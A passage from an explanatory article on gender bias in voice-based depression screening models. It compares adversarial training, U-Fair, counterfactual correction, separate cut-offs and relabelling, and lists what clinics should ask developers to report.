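where the four numbers are the depressed and healthy men and the depressed and healthy women. The effect would have to differ between the genders by as much as the whole average effect on vowel space. Cheong and colleagues sensibly recommend separate models only when each group has an adequate sample.

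### Training a model to ignore gender

Adversarial training makes it harder for a network to use gender at all. Kim and colleagues attached a gender detector to a speech network and trained the two together. The detector learns to identify gender from the network's internal features, while the training adjusts those features to make the detector fail:

total loss = depression loss + λ × gender loss, with the gradient of the gender loss reversed inside the speech network

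In one network, F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for depressed men and from 0.62 to 0.64 for depressed women. The gap barely changed because most of it came from the base rates in the test data, which changes to the network could not affect.

The largest improvement in the paper is also doubtful. Another network's overall F1 for depression rose from 0.39 to 0.58, but its F1 after training was 0.34 for men and 0.49 for women. An overall F1 must lie between the two groups' scores, so these figures cannot all describe the same predictions.

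### U-Fair

Cheong and colleagues took a different approach in *U-Fair*, which uses gender during training. Their network predicts a score for each of the eight PHQ-8 items and adds them up, so each item is a task of its own. The loss is the average, over men and women, of

sum over the eight items of [L/σ² + log σ]

L is the prediction error for one item in one gender, and σ is the model's uncertainty about that combination, learned during training. Dividing by σ² gives uncertain combinations less weight, and the log σ term keeps the model from assigning high uncertainty to everything.

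For any given error, the expression is smallest when σ² = 2L, so an item's weight settles at 1/(2L). An error of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and an error of 1 gives a weight of 0.5. The model therefore gives less weight to items it predicts badly for that gender. This makes sense if the answers are noisy, but it could also lead the model to neglect a symptom that men describe less clearly. By contrast, worst-group loss, which Junias and colleagues tested on interview transcripts, gives more weight to the group with the largest error.

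Low error can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it on a rarely reported symptom by predicting that nobody reports it. On DAIC-WOZ, slowness or restlessness received the highest weight for both genders, yet the trained model identified none of the few people who reported it.

| Dataset and training method | Overall sensitivity | Sensitivity ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, single task | 50% | 0.45 |
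| DAIC-WOZ, eight tasks with equal weights | 57% | 0.78 |
| DAIC-WOZ, uncertainty weights shared by both genders | 43% | 1.70 |
| DAIC-WOZ, U-Fair | 60% | 1.46 |
| E-DAIC, single task | 87% | 0.57 |
| E-DAIC, eight tasks with equal weights | 80% | 0.81 |
| E-DAIC, uncertainty weights shared by both genders | 26% | 2.31 |
| E-DAIC, U-Fair | 45% | 1.00 |

On DAIC-WOZ, the single-task model detected depression in women at less than half the rate it did in men. U-Fair reversed the gap, detecting depressed women at nearly one and a half times the rate for men, a ratio still well outside the accepted band of 0.80 to 1.20. Equal weights came closer to parity.

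On E-DAIC, U-Fair reached a perfect ratio, but overall sensitivity fell by almost half. The single-task model's published figures imply that it found at least 87% of depressed men and 50% of depressed women, so U-Fair detected a smaller share of both. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, warn of this "levelling down", in which a correction creates equality by making results worse. U-Fair raised the share of flags that were correct from 36% to 46%, but equal weights already met the 0.80 limit with a sensitivity of 80%.

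The paper's accuracy figures also need checking. It reports 90% accuracy for U-Fair on E-DAIC, but missing 55% of the depressed people in that test set would alone limit accuracy to about 85%.

### Subtracting gender's effect

The counterfactual method that Hu and colleagues published in December 2025 starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. In this graph, gender affects the prediction indirectly, when the model combines it with the voice, and directly, when gender alone raises or lowers the prediction. Hu and colleagues treat only the direct effect as bias.

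One method trains a branch that predicts depression from gender alone, alongside a main branch that receives both voice and gender. For each new person, the system calculates the two branches' combined prediction and subtracts the prediction it would make if it knew only the person's gender. To calculate that gender-only prediction, it replaces the main branch with a learned constant.

Suppose the gender branch adds 0.5 for women and subtracts 0.5 for men, the main branch gives a particular man and woman 0.3 each, and the constant is 0. The system flags anyone who scores above 0 as depressed. Without the correction, she scores 0.8 and he scores −0.2, so it flags only her. Subtracting the gender-only scores of 0.5 and −0.5 leaves both with 0.3, so it flags both. The real calculation passes the scores through a logarithmic function, but gender cancels in the same way if the outputs for "depressed"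 and "not depressed" mirror each other.

These are the numbers flagged before and after the correction:

| | Depressed women (of 7) | Depressed men (of 7) | Healthy women (of 17) | Healthy men (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 5 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 2 → 4 |
| Second network | 6 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 3 |

After the correction, the first network's F1, averaged over depressed and healthy people, rose from 0.58 to 0.65 for men and fell from 0.64 to 0.63 for women. The second network's F1 rose for both. But the first network still detected seven depressed people in total, with two more men and two fewer women than before.

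The correction also overshot. The first network was 2.6 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. After the correction the ratio was 0.72, although the two groups had almost the same depression rate. With seven depressed people of each gender, the overshoot could be chance. The result is good evidence that the subtraction changes whom the model flags, but weak evidence that it improves the detection of depression.

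### What else disappears with gender

Jones and Glocker give a general reason to be careful about removing gender information. What a recording contains can be divided into signs of the illness and features that only reveal gender. An ordinary model, given enough data, will use the gender features only if they improve its predictions, so if they don't, there is nothing to remove. If they do, and future patients resemble the people in the training data, removing them makes predictions worse. Removal can improve accuracy only if the link between gender and the label differs among future patients.

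*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three reasons why a diagnosis may be linked to a particular group. The illness may be more common in that group, it may look different there, or the people assigning labels may have applied different standards. Researchers often cannot tell from the data alone which reason applies, and each calls for a different response.

All three could apply to depression:

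- **More common:** The gender gap in the DAIC-WOZ training labels is close to the one in the pooled national surveys. A model that uses gender may therefore be fairly realistic about the general population. Hu and colleagues tested theirs on a group in which the rates happened to be equal, which favours removing gender.
- **Looks different:** Cameron and colleagues found that depression went with different spectral changes in Chinese men and women. If that finding holds up, a network that cannot distinguish men from women cannot learn it. The counterfactual method could, because its main branch still receives gender.
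- **Labelled differently:** If questionnaires miss more depressed men, a model that recognises male voices can learn to repeat the mistake.

The third possibility is the best argument for hiding gender. In an experiment with medical images, Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy. Accuracy tended to fall for that group when software could easily tell the groups apart. Otherwise, it did not fall significantly, because the model applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group to everyone. Software can easily detect gender from voices, so speech models are probably vulnerable. How much this matters depends on how many depressed men the labels miss, and the pooled PHQ-9 data show little sign of a large gap.

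### Separate cut-offs

Using a lower cut-off for men requires no retraining. Dang and colleagues set the disadvantaged group's cut-off so that sensitivity in that group matched sensitivity in the whole population in the training data, and left the other group's cut-off unchanged. Lowering a group's cut-off produces more false alarms in that group, as in the calculation for Kintsugi's voice tool.

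One objection to separate cut-offs is that a man and a woman with the same score would get different results because of their gender. Defenders can reply that the same score does not mean the same thing for both, so a shared cut-off already treats equally ill people differently. Jones and colleagues add that clinicians routinely consider risk factors, and that giving a model this information can be appropriate.

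That reply is only partly right. In the earlier example, every man's score is 0.5 too low, so cut-offs of 0.75 for women and 0.25 for men equalise both error rates. If depression affects 10% of women and 5% of men, a woman exactly at her cut-off has a 10% chance of being depressed, while a man at his has a 5% chance. A shared cut-off of 0.75 would flag everyone with at least a 10% chance of being depressed, but it would again find a smaller share of depressed men than of depressed women.

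The dispute is partly about what equal treatment means. It could mean that men and women who are ill have the same chance of being found, or that the service steps in at the same probability of illness for both. The first definition is easier to justify when a flag leads only to a confidential interview, and the second when it leads to anything more intrusive. Dang and colleagues similarly distinguish between settings, preferring separate cut-offs in primary care and reweighing in specialist care, where false alarms use up scarce resources.

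Using separate cut-offs for men and women also has practical problems. A cut-off chosen to catch 77% of the 26 depressed men in DAIC-WOZ might catch from about 58% to 89% of depressed men in general. A sample the size of the Kintsugi test's, with roughly 360 depressed men, would narrow that range to about nine percentage points. The system must also know each person's gender, and the developer has to decide which cut-off applies to a nonbinary person.

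None of this supports using different PHQ-9 cut-offs for men and women, because a model can score men too low even when the questionnaire does not.

### Changing the labels

Sometimes it is better to change what the model predicts. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* describes commercial software that recommended patients for preventive care. Because the software had learned to predict health costs, it gave White patients higher risk scores than African American patients. Predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead reduced the bias.

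Developers could add questions on anger, drinking and risk-taking to depression screening. Male-sensitive scales do not yet give a clearly better label, so developers could record these answers separately. A network built like U-Fair could predict anger as a ninth task without counting it towards the depression score. Researchers could check whether the answers help to predict a clinician's diagnosis in men, and in women, before using them in a label.

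Diagnostic interviews are the other option, but they take much longer than a questionnaire. To save time, the French student study that Dang and colleagues used asked everyone four screening questions and fully assessed only those with at least two symptoms. This design misses men who deny their symptoms, because they never reach the interview.

Interviewing a random sample of low scorers as well as the high scorers would help estimate how many depressed men the screening misses. If 150 of 1,000 men score high, a team could interview all of them and a random 85 of the other 850, counting each of those 85 ten times. That takes 235 interviews instead of 1,000. If four of the 85 turned out to be depressed, the estimate would be 40 missed cases among the low scorers, with a plausible range of about 16 to 98.

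### What a clinic should ask to see

*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) found that even the best systems it tested on E-DAIC worked better for some groups than others, such as younger and middle-aged men. An overall accuracy figure is therefore not enough. Before using a tool, a clinic should ask the developer for:

- **Raw counts by gender.** How many depressed and healthy women and men did the developer test, and how many of each did the tool flag at the cut-off the clinic will use? The clinic can calculate any of the usual fairness measures from these counts, whereas a single ratio can hide low sensitivity in both groups.
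- **Confidence intervals.** *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* gives 95% intervals for its fairness measures by sex, age and education. To estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 10 points, a developer needs about 80 depressed men. If 5% of men are depressed, that means testing 1,600.
- **Indeterminate results.** The share of women and men who got no clear answer, and how many of them were depressed.
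- **The source of the labels.** A tool tested only against the PHQ could share its mistakes.
- **Results before and after any correction.** These should include sensitivity and false alarms for each gender, so that levelling down is visible.
- **Results for other groups.** Dang and colleagues found that correcting for one characteristic often made the model less fair on another.
- **A rule for people outside the two categories.** The developer should explain what the tool does when someone is nonbinary or does not give a gender.

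The clinic should then run the tool for a trial period without acting on its results, and interview the patients it flags and a random sample of the men and women it doesn't. Interviewing only flagged patients would show how often a flag is right, but not how many depressed men or women the tool misses.
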